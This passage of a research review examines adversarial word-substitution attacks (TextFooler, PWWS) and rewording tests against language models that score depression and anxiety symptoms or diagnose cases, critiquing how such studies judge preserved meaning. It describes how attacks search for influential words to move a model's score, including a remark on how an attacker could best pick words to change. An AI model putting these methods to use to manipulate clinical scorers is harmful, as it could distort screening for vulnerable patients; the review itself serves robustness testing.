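The attack selects "tired", which shifts the score by −0.7. But under the SINAI anchors the lower score may well be correct, because feeling tired is usually easier to bear than feeling drained. "Emptied" makes the sentence odd, so "sapped" is the only fair test, and its shift of −0.1 could easily be noise. The attack therefore shows no fault in this scorer, but it would still count towards the attack's success rate.

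The same swap would be a fairer test on the PHQ-9, because the frequency ("most afternoons") hasn't changed. A scorer that followed the PHQ-9 closely should give both versions the same score, so a drop of 0.7 would be an error.

A paraphrase might expose a fault under either set of anchors. "Most afternoons I've got nothing left in the tank, and the housework takes me twice as long" is at least as strong as the original. If the average score fell to 1.2 and stayed there in new runs, the scorer would have mishandled a common idiom.

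### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

Jin and colleagues had two judges look at 100 film-review sentences altered by TextFooler. The labels the judges gave to the original and altered versions matched 92% of the time, and the sentences scored 0.91 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. They argue that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked ten online workers per pair whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of another synonym attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues had set 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a valid attack.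 (The 38% in their abstract is the share of altered texts with new grammatical errors, not the share with a changed meaning.)

In one TextFooler example, a reviewer calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. "Just memorable" is arguably more favorable, so the new label is defensible. The same kind of swap could turn "I hardly sleep" into a sentence that should get a lower symptom score.

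Morris and colleagues then required much closer matches between words and between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average meaning rating rose to about 4. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% on five datasets to 5–15%, which showed that most of its earlier success had come from loose standards.

The lower figures aren't an exact measure of valid attacks either. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that stricter similarity limits favour replacing a word with another form of the same word, such as "recommend" with "recommends". The grammar checker misses many of the errors this causes. When Chiang and Lee added wrong verb forms to 1,039 correct texts, averaging 4.37 per text, the checker reported only 0.97 errors per text.

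They also examined why an attack called PWWS makes bad substitutions. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words and the synonyms for each sense, but it ignores which sense a sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", PWWS can replace "recommend" with "commend", but it may equally well choose "urge", which belongs to another sense. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news items, only 20% received a synonym for the right sense, and 75% received one for a different sense. These shares are approximate because a program identified the senses. Belde and colleagues took their synonyms from WordNet in the same way, which is a reason to doubt that the rewordings behind their near-perfect success rates kept the meaning.

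TextFooler's source of synonyms does no better. Chiang and Lee found that the 30 nearest words in its embedding included, on average, 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word and about one for a wrong sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. Some of these might still fit, because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, but the filters have to remove many words.

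A search can also make the problem worse by favouring sentences in which a swap changes the meaning. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) took one pair of synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", and slightly altered the sentence around them until the swap changed a classifier's verdict. People then judged the sentiment of 100 of these altered sentences and of the originals, before and after the swap. By their judgements, the swap preserved the sentiment in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the altered ones. In one altered sentence, the swap turns a "bad" high school production of musicals into an "unhealthy" one.

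Even the 85% calls for caution in symptom scoring, because these were single swaps from a list researchers had prepared for this purpose, and people only had to tell positive from negative. Replacing "miserable" with "sad" keeps the text negative. A four-level scale should register more changes than a two-level one, although none of these studies measured how many.

Counting every changed score as a successful attack can be misleading when some word swaps change the meaning. Suppose 15 out of 100 swaps change how severe a symptom sounds, and the scorer rightly changes its score for all of them. Suppose it also wrongly changes its score for 5% of the 85 swaps that keep the meaning, or about four. The attack would then appear to succeed about 19 times, but the scorer would be right in 15 of those cases.

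Automatic checks can miss when an attack changes a text's meaning or turns it into nonsense. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a competition entry that attacked misinformation classifiers by deleting words and replacing others with a language model's guesses. The attack did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that 7% of the samples they read kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all the samples they read came from attacks on a classifier specially trained to resist such attacks, which probably forced more drastic changes.

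### Why sentence similarity is a weak check

The usual automatic check starts with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Sentences about similar things should get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors u and v, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two sentence vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. TextFooler used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to produce these vectors in 2019, and *RL-ATTACK* (2026) still uses the encoder to measure how well an attack preserves meaning.

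Two sentences that share nearly all their words get similar vectors, whatever the remaining words mean. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news items with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Similarity fell about as much for antonyms as for synonyms. Even with random common words, it mostly stayed above 0.80, and many attacks set their acceptance threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The embedding that TextFooler uses to find synonyms excludes antonyms fairly well, but it can't filter out words with the wrong sense.

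A few short words often carry the most important information in a description of symptoms. Adding "no" before "trouble" reverses the meaning of "I have trouble sleeping". "Last year" puts a symptom outside the two weeks that the BDI-II covers, and "a bit" or "completely" changes how severe it is. Chiang and Lee didn't test changes to time or severity, but these also leave most of the sentence intact, so the check probably misses many of them. The problem is worse in long messages, because altering one sentence makes little difference to the message's vector.

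The check can also reject good paraphrases. The earlier remark about getting to know the small hours shares almost no words with the plain statement about waking at three. A strict threshold would probably exclude this pair, even though the pair could expose a serious weakness in a scorer. A similarity filter therefore tends to accept rewrites that change the meaning slightly and reject those that change the wording a lot, which is nearly the opposite of what a paraphrase test needs.

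### Two-way entailment

A stricter test is whether the original text and the altered text entail each other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. TextFooler can fail this test by making a word more specific. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, the first no longer entails it, because the kid might be a boy. "A girl is running" still entails "a kid is running", so checking only one direction could miss the change.

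Two-way entailment requires each text to imply the other. One study of medical diagnosis, covered later, checks its rewordings this way. The table applies the test to short statements about sleep and energy.

| Change | Original | New text | Original implies new text | New text implies original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synonym | I can't get to sleep | I can't fall asleep | yes | yes |
| negation | I have trouble sleeping | I have no trouble sleeping | no | no |
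| time | I'm sleeping badly | I slept badly last year | no | no |
| severity | I'm exhausted | I'm tired | yes | no |
| added detail | I wake early | I wake early and worry | no | yes |

Only a synonym passes the entailment test in both directions. Testing only whether the original word implies its replacement would allow "tired" to replace "exhausted", since an exhausted person is tired. The reverse test rejects the swap because a tired person needn't be exhausted.

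Researchers can automate the test by using a model to check whether each sentence entails the other. But these models can also be fooled. When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a version of BERT trained for this task, its accuracy fell from 89% to 4%. Some of the successful attacks probably did change the meaning, as replacing "kid" with "girl" does, and current models are much stronger than BERT. Still, anyone who uses a model to approve rewordings should first test how well it judges them.

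### Why clinicians should judge the pairs

Even a perfect entailment model would leave some pairs undecided, because people disagree about whether "miserable" implies "very sad", or whether somebody who feels "worn out" must also feel "drained". The same person may even judge these differently in different company. Someone who rarely complains may say "a bit low" about a state that another person calls "awful". An entailment model compares the meanings of two sentences, but it can't measure how much distress a particular speaker wants to express.

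The test also does not depend on which instrument is being scored. It rejects changing "my son" to "my child", even though the change makes no difference to a sleep score. It might accept replacing one description of sadness with another that most readers find equivalent, even though one of them is closer to the BDI-II's highest-scoring sadness statement, about being unable to stand it. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case outside medicine. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

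A paraphrase keeps the meaning for a symptom scorer if a trained person would give the original and the altered text the same item score. Clinicians who use the instrument can judge this, but online workers paid a few cents to compare sentences generally can't. The clinicians should score the versions separately, without knowing which is the original, because seeing them side by side draws attention to the words they share.

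They should also score some unchanged texts twice. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) includes original texts in the set that people label, because readers make mistakes on ordinary texts too. Clinicians' scores will also vary, so a rewording has changed the meaning only if it shifts their scores more than a second reading of the same text does.

One clinician per pair isn't enough. In the first survey by Morris and colleagues, typically only about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five answers. Clinicians with a shared scale should agree more often, but probably not on every borderline word. If they still disagree about whether two versions deserve the same score, a change in the model's score can't count as an error.

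## Experiments that alter mental-health text

A direct test of a synonym attack on a symptom scorer would take messages that people wrote about themselves, replace words with synonyms that clinicians accept as equivalent, and measure how far the scores move beyond the noise floor. None of the experiments below does all of this. The closest one measured shifts in HADS scores, but the changes in the text came from speech-recognition errors and weren't chosen to keep the meaning. Another kept the meaning but put the text in a different language. The rest altered, removed or hid revealing words, then had models name a disorder, recognise a depression forum or reply to the writer, none of which requires a severity score.

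### Speech-recognition errors and HADS scores

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, had three language models estimate HADS anxiety and depression totals for 111 people in Scotland. During the Covid lockdown, each person recorded one or two minutes of speech about daily life and filled in the HADS on the same day. Their median age was 62, and most scored in the normal range. The transcripts averaged only 152 words, which gave the models much less information than a clinical interview would.

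Each recording had four transcripts. A person typed one, and three versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, produced the others. Whisper made between 8.6 and 10.1 errors per 100 words, or about 13 to 15 in an average transcript. Nearly half of the errors were missing words, and Whisper is especially likely to leave out hesitations such as "erm". The models scored every transcript three times, and Loweimi and colleagues compared the average score for each Whisper transcript with the average for the human one.

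| Model | Average difference, anxiety | Average difference, depression | Estimates that moved by 1 point or less | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.8–0.9 | 73–81% | 0.89–0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9–1.0 | 0.5 | 79–80% | 0.95–0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8–2.1 | 1.5–1.7 | 37–46% | 0.75–0.82 on human transcripts, 0.36–0.38 on the least accurate Whisper ones |

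The differences are in points on a scale from 0 to 21, and the ranges cover the three versions of Whisper. The last column gives the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated runs place the speakers in exactly the same relative positions. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor.

These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the errors made people look better or worse overall. Loweimi and colleagues did not count how often scores changed band, but the borderline band of the HADS covers only totals from 8 to 10, so Llama's typical shift in anxiety is almost as wide as the band.

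Some of the difference between two transcripts is random variation between runs. The published figures allow a rough check of how much. If single runs agree at a level r, averages of three runs agree at

3r / (1 + 2r)

For Phi-4, r is about 0.90, so its scores from human and Whisper transcripts should have correlated at about 0.96 if the choice of transcript made no difference. They correlated at 0.75 to 0.87. For Gemma, the expected correlation was about 0.98, and the observed correlations were 0.83 to 0.87. These comparisons are approximate because the agreement figures use the scores themselves, while the correlations use people's rank order. The choice of transcript therefore changed both models' scores by more than chance would explain, even though the average shift was a point or less.

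Small shifts in points can also make a scorer look more stable than it is. Gemma's depression estimates moved by only half a point, but this changed the order in which it ranked the speakers. That can happen only if the estimates were already close together.

Llama 3.1 8B's result is the most worrying of the three because SINAI used the same model for its scorer. On the least accurate transcripts, the model's two sets of anxiety scores ranked people differently. Their correlation was 0.57, whereas random variation alone would have lowered it to about 0.75. Part of the model's two-point shift is therefore noise, but probably not all of it. Loweimi and colleagues used a different prompt and questionnaire from SINAI, so their figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that the noise floor of SINAI's scorer, which is unknown, could be high.

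Loweimi and colleagues also found a significant difference between Llama's three runs on those transcripts and took it as a sign of a systematic effect. The runs differed only in their random sampling, so it's hard to see what could have caused a systematic effect. They ran this test 24 times across models, transcripts and subscales, so one or two significant results would be expected by chance.

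### The effect of "erm"

Transcription errors sometimes made a model's scores more accurate. Phi-4's anxiety scores based on human transcripts had a correlation of 0.47 with the speakers' own questionnaires. The correlation rose to 0.50 with transcripts from two versions of Whisper, but fell to 0.43 with transcripts from the most accurate version.

Loweimi and colleagues attribute the rise to the missing hesitations. The models had to list the words that influenced each score, and "erm" dominated Phi-4's list for anxiety. Older people often hesitate for reasons unrelated to anxiety, so Phi-4 was probably treating an ordinary habit of speech as a symptom. Whisper removed this misleading clue by dropping the "erm"s.

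This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Loweimi and colleagues never deleted only "erm" from a transcript, and Whisper changed many other words at the same time. A rise of 0.03 among 111 people could easily be due to chance. The correlation also fell with the most accurate version of Whisper, which the explanation has to account for. And the prompt included an instruction to look for hesitation markers, with "erm" as the first example, so the instruction may have created the weakness.

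If the explanation is right, a word with no meaning of its own can change a symptom score. The HADS has questions about how tense or worried people feel but none about hesitant speech, so a scorer that followed it closely should give the same anxiety score with or without the "erm"s. The explanation would also mean that when rewording shifts a score, the original score may be the wrong one. A test that measures only the shift can't show which score is wrong.

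An attacker could choose which words to change from the lists of influential words that a scorer returns with its scores, but these lists seem to be an unreliable guide. Between 19% and 23% of the words and phrases that Llama cited did not appear in the transcript, and many of these were clinical labels such as "social withdrawal". For Phi-4 and Gemma the share was only about 5% to 7%, but even they often cited different words when they scored the same transcript again. Lists from different models overlapped even less. For depression, two models' lists shared only 7% to 17% of their combined words, although the models' scores agreed fairly well. An attacker would do better to delete words one at a time and measure how the score changes, as TextFooler does.

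Nobody checked whether the Whisper transcripts kept the speakers' meaning, so the averages mix harmless errors, such as a lost "erm", with errors that change the meaning, such as a lost "not". The errors were also accidental, not chosen to move a score as far as possible, so they resemble natural rewording more than an attack. All three models are small open ones from 2024 that newer models have superseded, so the exact shifts may not hold for current scorers.

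### The same posts in English and Chinese

A careful translation changes every word of a message but keeps its meaning. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) used translation to test GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models sorted social media posts into four levels of depression (minimal, mild, moderate and severe), once in the original English and once in Chinese.

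The translation program DeepL produced the Chinese versions. To check that the meaning stayed the same, Xu and Hu had another model, GPT-4.1, compare the translations with the originals, and they read a random sample themselves. They also dealt with random variation more thoroughly than most researchers, by having the models classify every post 30 times in each language at their least random setting and using the most frequent answer.

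Xu and Hu coded the four levels from 0 to 3 and subtracted the correct level from the model's answer. The correct level is the same for both versions of a post, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other:

(Chinese score − correct score) − (English score − correct score) = Chinese score − English score

The right-hand side is the score shift, so this experiment is one of the few in mental health that measure how a severity score changes while the text's meaning stays roughly constant.

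GPT-4o underestimated depression severity in 43 posts only when they were in Chinese and in 11 only when they were in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. If language made no difference, the two counts for each model should be about equal. The gap was widest for posts with moderate or severe depression, where an underestimate does the most harm.

Overall accuracy obscured most of the increase in underestimates. GPT-4o put 44.6% of the posts in the right category in English and 43.3% in Chinese. The drop is small because GPT-4o also overestimated fewer posts in Chinese. It overestimated 38 posts only in English and 19 only in Chinese. In Chinese it made 32 more underestimates and 19 fewer overestimates, a net increase of 13 errors. Since 13 errors correspond to 1.3 percentage points, the test must have used about 1,000 posts, and the extra underestimates amount to about 3% of them.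 Qwen3's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 41.7%, with no clear change in its overestimates.

Even at three in a hundred, the shifts matter because most go in the same direction and everyone who writes in the affected language is exposed to them.

The experiment does not show what caused the shift, because Xu and Hu translated the instructions along with the posts. The models may have applied a stricter standard because of the language of the instructions rather than the wording of the post. Testing Chinese posts with English instructions would have separated these two explanations. Xu and Hu repeated the test with a different translation method and without the sentence that assigned the model a role. The direction of the effect stayed the same, although its size varied, so a quirk of DeepL is unlikely to explain it.

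Xu and Hu suggest that the models give lower severity ratings in Chinese because they learn different cultural attitudes to mental illness from Chinese training text. Both models gave more stigmatising answers to most questionnaires about mental illness when the questions were in Chinese. They also missed more stigmatising remarks in Chinese chatbot conversations. Qwen3 detected 44.1% of them, compared with 54.7% in English. These results fit the cultural explanation, but the experiments don't show that a model's stigma lowers its severity ratings. A simpler possible explanation is that the models treat common Chinese translations of words like "miserable" as milder than the English words.

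This result is indirect evidence about synonyms, because a person screened in English won't switch to Chinese to lower a score. It does show that two versions of a message can pass a check for equal meaning and still get different severity ratings. The models were also larger than those in the HADS experiment, although OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since its release in 2024, and Qwen3 dates from 2025.

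### Random changes to words and sentences

In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered text in a way closer to synonym substitution, but the task they gave the models was further from symptom scoring. They tested six general-purpose models and six that developers had adapted for mental health. The models read posts about mental health and named the disorder, and the researchers altered the posts at three levels.

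| Level | Alterations | Chance of alteration at low, medium and high intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Character | deleting, inserting, replacing, swapping or repeating characters; changing capitals; using look-alike characters | 1%, 2%, 7% |
| Word | deleting, inserting or replacing words; misspelling; changing word forms; abbreviating; removing very common words | 2%, 6%, 20% |
| Sentence | inserting irrelevant text; switching between active and passive; changing negation; altering punctuation | 1%, 5%, 20% (10% for irrelevant text) |

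One of the word-level methods replaces words, but there is no good reason to call the replacements synonyms. The appendix that describes the methods gives the probability of a replacement but not what the new word is. It also states that the program needs no outside software. WordNet or a word embedding would normally come from outside, so any synonyms would have to come from a list inside the program.

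Several of the other methods clearly change the meaning, especially the one that alters negation. Removing very common words can also reverse a statement, because many standard lists of such words include "not". Switching a sentence from active to passive usually keeps the meaning, but Xiong and colleagues don't report results for it separately.

They found that accuracy fell markedly for every model as the alterations became heavier. The one model for which they state the fall in numbers is Simpsybot, a mental-health chatbot, which went from 50% to 21%. On unaltered posts, the general-purpose models started from a higher level:

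| General-purpose model | Accuracy on unaltered posts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% |

Xiong and colleagues also rank the models by robustness, but the ranking contradicts their text. Simpsybot ranks third of twelve at naming disorders in altered posts, although they describe it as the least robust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks third for the quality of its replies to altered messages, although they write that its replies worsened more than any other model's. Both contradictions disappear if the rows for these two tasks were swapped by mistake. In that case, GPT-5.1 was the most robust at naming disorders and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third, while GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 were ninth and tenth. A rank doesn't show how much accuracy a model lost, so even GPT-5.1 may have lost a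 lot.

It's hard to say whether these results overstate or understate the danger of a synonym attack. Many of the altered posts no longer mean the same thing, so a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. But the program picked words at random, and an attack like TextFooler, which searches for the words that most affect the model's answer, could be more effective.

In a separate part of the test, another model rated the quality of replies to people in distress on a scale from 0 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell from 4.59 to 1.92 under the heaviest alterations. This is a large drop, but anyone would find a garbled message hard to answer well, and the ratings measure reply quality rather than symptom scoring.

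The benchmark did include a severity task, in which the models rated depression from 0 to 5 in 1,339 Chinese dialogues. The ratings of the best two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, correlated at 0.82 with the correct levels. Xiong and colleagues did not alter these dialogues. Running the same program on them would have given a first measure of how altered wording affects a severity score, even without proper synonyms. Newer releases have superseded all six general-purpose models.

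In *Beyond Semantics*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to Reddit posts, such as a missing letter or a letter from a neighbouring key. Each character had a chance of between 5% and 25% of being altered. A few typing errors don't change the meaning for a human reader. At 5%, roughly one five-letter word in four contains an error, but at 25% three in four do, which must make some posts hard to read. All the classifiers became worse at telling stressed writers from others. Ruan and colleagues also had posts graded for four levels of depression, but they report the effect of typing errors only for the yes-or-no question about stress.

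### Removing the telling words

If a model relies on a few obvious words to recognise depression, a person could avoid detection by not using them. Tang (2026) tested this in a doctoral dissertation, *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being*, on classifiers that separate posts in a Reddit forum for anxiety and depression from posts in forums about relationships, personal conflicts, cooking and healthy food. Tang collected the posts in 2022 and 2023 and first published the experiments in 2024 and 2025.

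For each training set, Tang picked ten influential topic words and their common variants, then either deleted them from the test posts or replaced them with "nothing". In Tang's example, "i have very good relationship with my friend" becomes "i have very good with my" or "i have very good nothing with my nothing". Neither edit keeps the meaning or uses a synonym.

The changes had little effect. BERT and MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained on mental-health text, lost 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy from starting levels of 96% to 99%. The largest loss was 5.3 points, for an older kind of classifier that counts individual words. In another test, the same classifier's accuracy rose by 2.3 points after the words were removed.

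The accuracy figures give little support to Tang's conclusion that MentalBERT depends on explicit mental-health terms while BERT picks up subtler clues. On personal stories, removing the terms lowered each model's accuracy by 0.6 points, and replacing them lowered BERT's by 0.6 and MentalBERT's by 0.7. The difference Tang points to is mainly one of statistical significance, and with thousands of test posts a tiny effect can be significant.

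Another of Tang's experiments suggests that the small losses may not mean these classifiers would resist a synonym attack. Tang shuffled the sentences of posts, first within a single post and then across posts from the same category, so that one "post" could contain sentences by several people. BERT and MentalBERT still scored between 95% and 100% on the shuffled posts, and in several cases did better than on the originals.

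No single person wrote those posts, so there was no state of mind to detect, and the classifiers must have been recognising what kind of forum the sentences came from. That task is easy because a post about depression differs from one about cooking in almost every line, so removing ten words still leaves many clues. A symptom scorer has the harder task of deciding whether one sentence about sleep deserves a 1 or a 2, often with no other sentence to use as evidence. The classifiers' robustness is therefore weak evidence that a symptom scorer would be robust.

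The depression labels also limit the result, because they came from the forum where each post appeared rather than from a diagnosis or questionnaire. BERT, released in 2018, is also far older than the models developers now use for symptom scoring.

Elsewhere in the dissertation, Tang tests a model that does score symptoms. A version of GPT-4 estimated PHQ-8 totals for 47 of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, with an average error of 2.9 to 4.4 points on its first attempt, depending on the background material it received. Tang did not apply the word changes to those interviews.

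### Suicidal thoughts in indirect words

People with suicidal thoughts often hint at them rather than state them outright. A scorer that misses the hint would score the PHQ-9's ninth item too low, whatever happens to the total. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) constructed 1,308 texts to test how models respond to such hints.

Li and colleagues used a language model to write the texts. They gave it a stressful situation, such as unemployment or bereavement, and a pattern of thought that psychologists associate with suicide risk, such as seeing everything as total success or total failure. The model then turned an explicit statement into an indirect one. In one example, a thought about death became "staring at a blank screen" after a factory closure. Two annotators read each text, and the researchers kept it only if both found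 suicidal thoughts in it.

Eight models replied to the texts, and GPT-4 judged the replies. A suitable reply had to avoid making the person feel worse, go beyond general reassurance, and encourage them to seek help from professionals or other people. GPT-4 also scored each reply from 0 to 100, and Li and colleagues counted anything below 60 as harmful. In a second round, they used the system prompt to warn the models that the person had been expressing concerns about purpose, belonging and meaning.

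| Model | Suitable replies | Suitable with warning | Harmful replies | Harmful with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.7% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.1% | 53.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 34.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 62.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 48.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9% | 36.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
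| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | 35.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute the low shares of suitable replies to a failure to detect suicidal thoughts, but their second round casts doubt on this. If the models had failed only because they didn't detect the hint, a warning should have led to more suitable replies, yet six of the eight models gave fewer. A model can detect distress and still give an unsuitable reply, for instance by expressing sympathy at length without suggesting that the person talk to anyone. The warning was rather vague and never mentioned suicide, so the result doesn't settle whether detection was the problem.

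The fall in harmful replies fits the missed-hint explanation better. With the warning, the share of harmful replies fell for seven models, by more than half for four of them, including Llama 3.1 70B, and by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the worst replies therefore probably came from models that had missed the hint in an indirect message. A scorer built on the same model might miss it too, but Li and colleagues did not ask the models for scores.

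They also didn't compare each indirect text with a plain version of the same text, so it's unclear how much of a poor reply was due to the indirect wording and how much to the situation described. Pairing each text with the explicit statement behind it wouldn't have solved this, because the two differ in meaning. Many people stare at a blank screen without thinking about death, so a lower score for the indirect text could be correct.

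All eight models are now several generations old. Newer ones may recognise more of these hints, but the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two Llama models shows that the choice of model mattered a lot even among systems of roughly the same age. Developers who build scorers on small open models, as SINAI did, can't assume that those models have the strengths of the best commercial ones.

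## Experiments on medical diagnosis, deception and automated grading

Researchers outside mental health have tested rewording under tighter control, partly because their tasks make such control easier. An exam question about a diagnosis has one right answer, so a model that answers two wordings of it differently must be wrong at least once. Some of the experiments below use small open models that are also used to score symptoms, and others use a similar graded scale, but none produces a symptom score.

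### Two hundred medical questions in ten wordings

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions each from DiagnosisQA and MedQA and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each question in ten ways. Some rewrites swapped clinical terms for everyday ones, or the reverse. Others expanded abbreviations, reordered sentences, turned active verbs passive or reworded the closing question. The researchers kept the answer options the same and told GPT-4o mini not to change negation, timing, severity, numbers or drugs.

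The 2,000 rewordings then went through three checks.

1. Three models trained to judge entailment compared each rewording with its original in both directions. A rewording passed if at least two of the three gave entailment a probability of 85% or more each way. This left 1,776.
2. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and the medical model MedLLaMA3, judged whether the clinical meaning was exactly the same. They rejected 23.
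3. A clinician reviewed all 1,776 without seeing the models' verdicts, then looked again at the 23 rejected ones and reinstated eight. This left 1,761.

This procedure is far stricter than the similarity thresholds in most synonym attacks, but it relies on one clinician, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. GPT-4o mini could also leave a question unchanged if it found no safe way to make the requested change. The program tried up to three times to replace near-copies, but any that remained would make the models look more consistent than they are.

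Alkaeed and colleagues gave the questions to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, seven of them general and nine adapted for medicine. They took the letter from A to E to which each model assigned the highest probability as its answer, rather than letting it write freely. Each model therefore always gives the same answer to the same text, so any change in its answer comes from the wording.

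Their first measure, answer change, is the share of a question's accepted rewordings that get a different answer from the original:

answer change = (rewordings answered differently from the original) / (all accepted rewordings)

The second measure, worst-case instability, is the share of questions for which the model gets at least one version right and at least one wrong, counting the original as a version.

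Average answer change ranged from 7% to 17%, depending on the model and the collection. Worst-case instability was higher, from 15% to 37%. Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in SINAI's scorer, changed 7% of its answers on DiagnosisQA but was unstable on 20% of the questions. Average change is closer to the risk from natural rewording, and worst-case instability is closer to the risk from an attack. Even the worst-case figures are probably too low, because GPT-4o mini wrote the rewordings without any feedback from the models.

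The changes were concentrated in certain questions. If every question had the same 7% chance of change per rewording, about nine rewordings each would have affected nearly half of the questions at least once. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count towards instability, but Llama got 80% of the original questions right, so this probably doesn't fully explain why fewer questions were counted as unstable. If symptom scores behave in the same way, the average shift could be small even though a minority of messages have scores that depend heavily on wording.

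### Why medical training did not reliably help

Seven of the medical models have a general counterpart of the same family and size. In the table, the general model's figure comes before each arrow and the medical model's comes after it.

| General model → medical version | Accuracy, MedQA | Unstable questions, DiagnosisQA | Unstable questions, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → MedQwen2.5 | 29% → 29% | 25% → 26% | 15% → 20% |
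| Qwen2.5 3B → MedQwen2.5 | 40% → 40% | 30% → 30% | 36% → 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B → MedLLaMA 3.2 | 54% → 55% | 25% → 30% | 33% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → MedQwen2.5 | 49% → 52% | 30% → 30% | 18% → 32% |
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral | 38% → 36% | 28% → 34% | 27% → 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → MedLLaMA 3 | 66% → 51% | 20% → 24% | 26% → 29% |
| Qwen3 8B → Qwen3 Biomedical | 56% → 72% | 28% → 18% | 32% → 37% |

The smallest Qwen model had the lowest instability on MedQA but answered only 29% of the questions correctly. A model that was always wrong would have an instability of zero, so the measure means little without accuracy.

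Medical training made instability worse more often than better. However, when Alkaeed and colleagues tested the difference in answer change for each pair on each collection, only one of the 14 comparisons was significant at the 5% level. The medical version of Qwen2.5 7B changed 5 percentage points more of its MedQA answers than its counterpart. One significant result in 14 could easily be chance. With about 100 questions per collection, the tests could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

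Alkaeed and colleagues suggest that the quality of the medical training matters more than whether a model has had any, and that poor training can erase some of a model's general ability, but they didn't test either idea. A simpler explanation is that medical training teaches facts and vocabulary, but usually doesn't reward a model for giving the same answer to two wordings of a question. Qwen3 fits this explanation. Its medical version was 16 percentage points more accurate on MedQA than its general version, yet it was unstable on more of the questions. In other cases, the training may have had little effect. The 3B MedQwen2.5 matches its general counterpart in accuracy and average confidence on both collections. A developer who trains a symptom scorer on mental-health text therefore can't assume that its scores will depend less on wording.

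Compression had a clearer effect. Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models with their weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, then repeated the test on eight of them at the full 16 bits. Instability was higher with compression in 13 of the 16 comparisons. They describe the effect as small, and for most models it was. But for Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, answer change rose from 3% to 7% and instability from 12% to 20%. A clinic that compresses a scorer to run it on its own computers should test the compressed version.

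Rewording the closing question disrupted answers most. Replacing clinical terms with everyday language also changed many answers, especially on MedQA. This second result is more relevant to symptom scoring, because patients mostly use everyday language and rating scales use more clinical terms. Changing abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice disrupted answers least, perhaps because these edits alter fewer words.

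The models' confidence was only weakly related to how often their answers changed. Qwen2.5 3B had an average confidence of 90% on MedQA but got 40% right. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to a clinician could therefore miss many cases in which the result depended on the wording.

### Vague patients and patients who invent symptoms

Those models read finished case descriptions. In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), models instead questioned a simulated patient and then named a diagnosis. The study used 85 cases from practical medical exams. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient from a script that fixed the patient's behavior, and five other models each played the doctor, with up to 20 turns of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

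| Patient's behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
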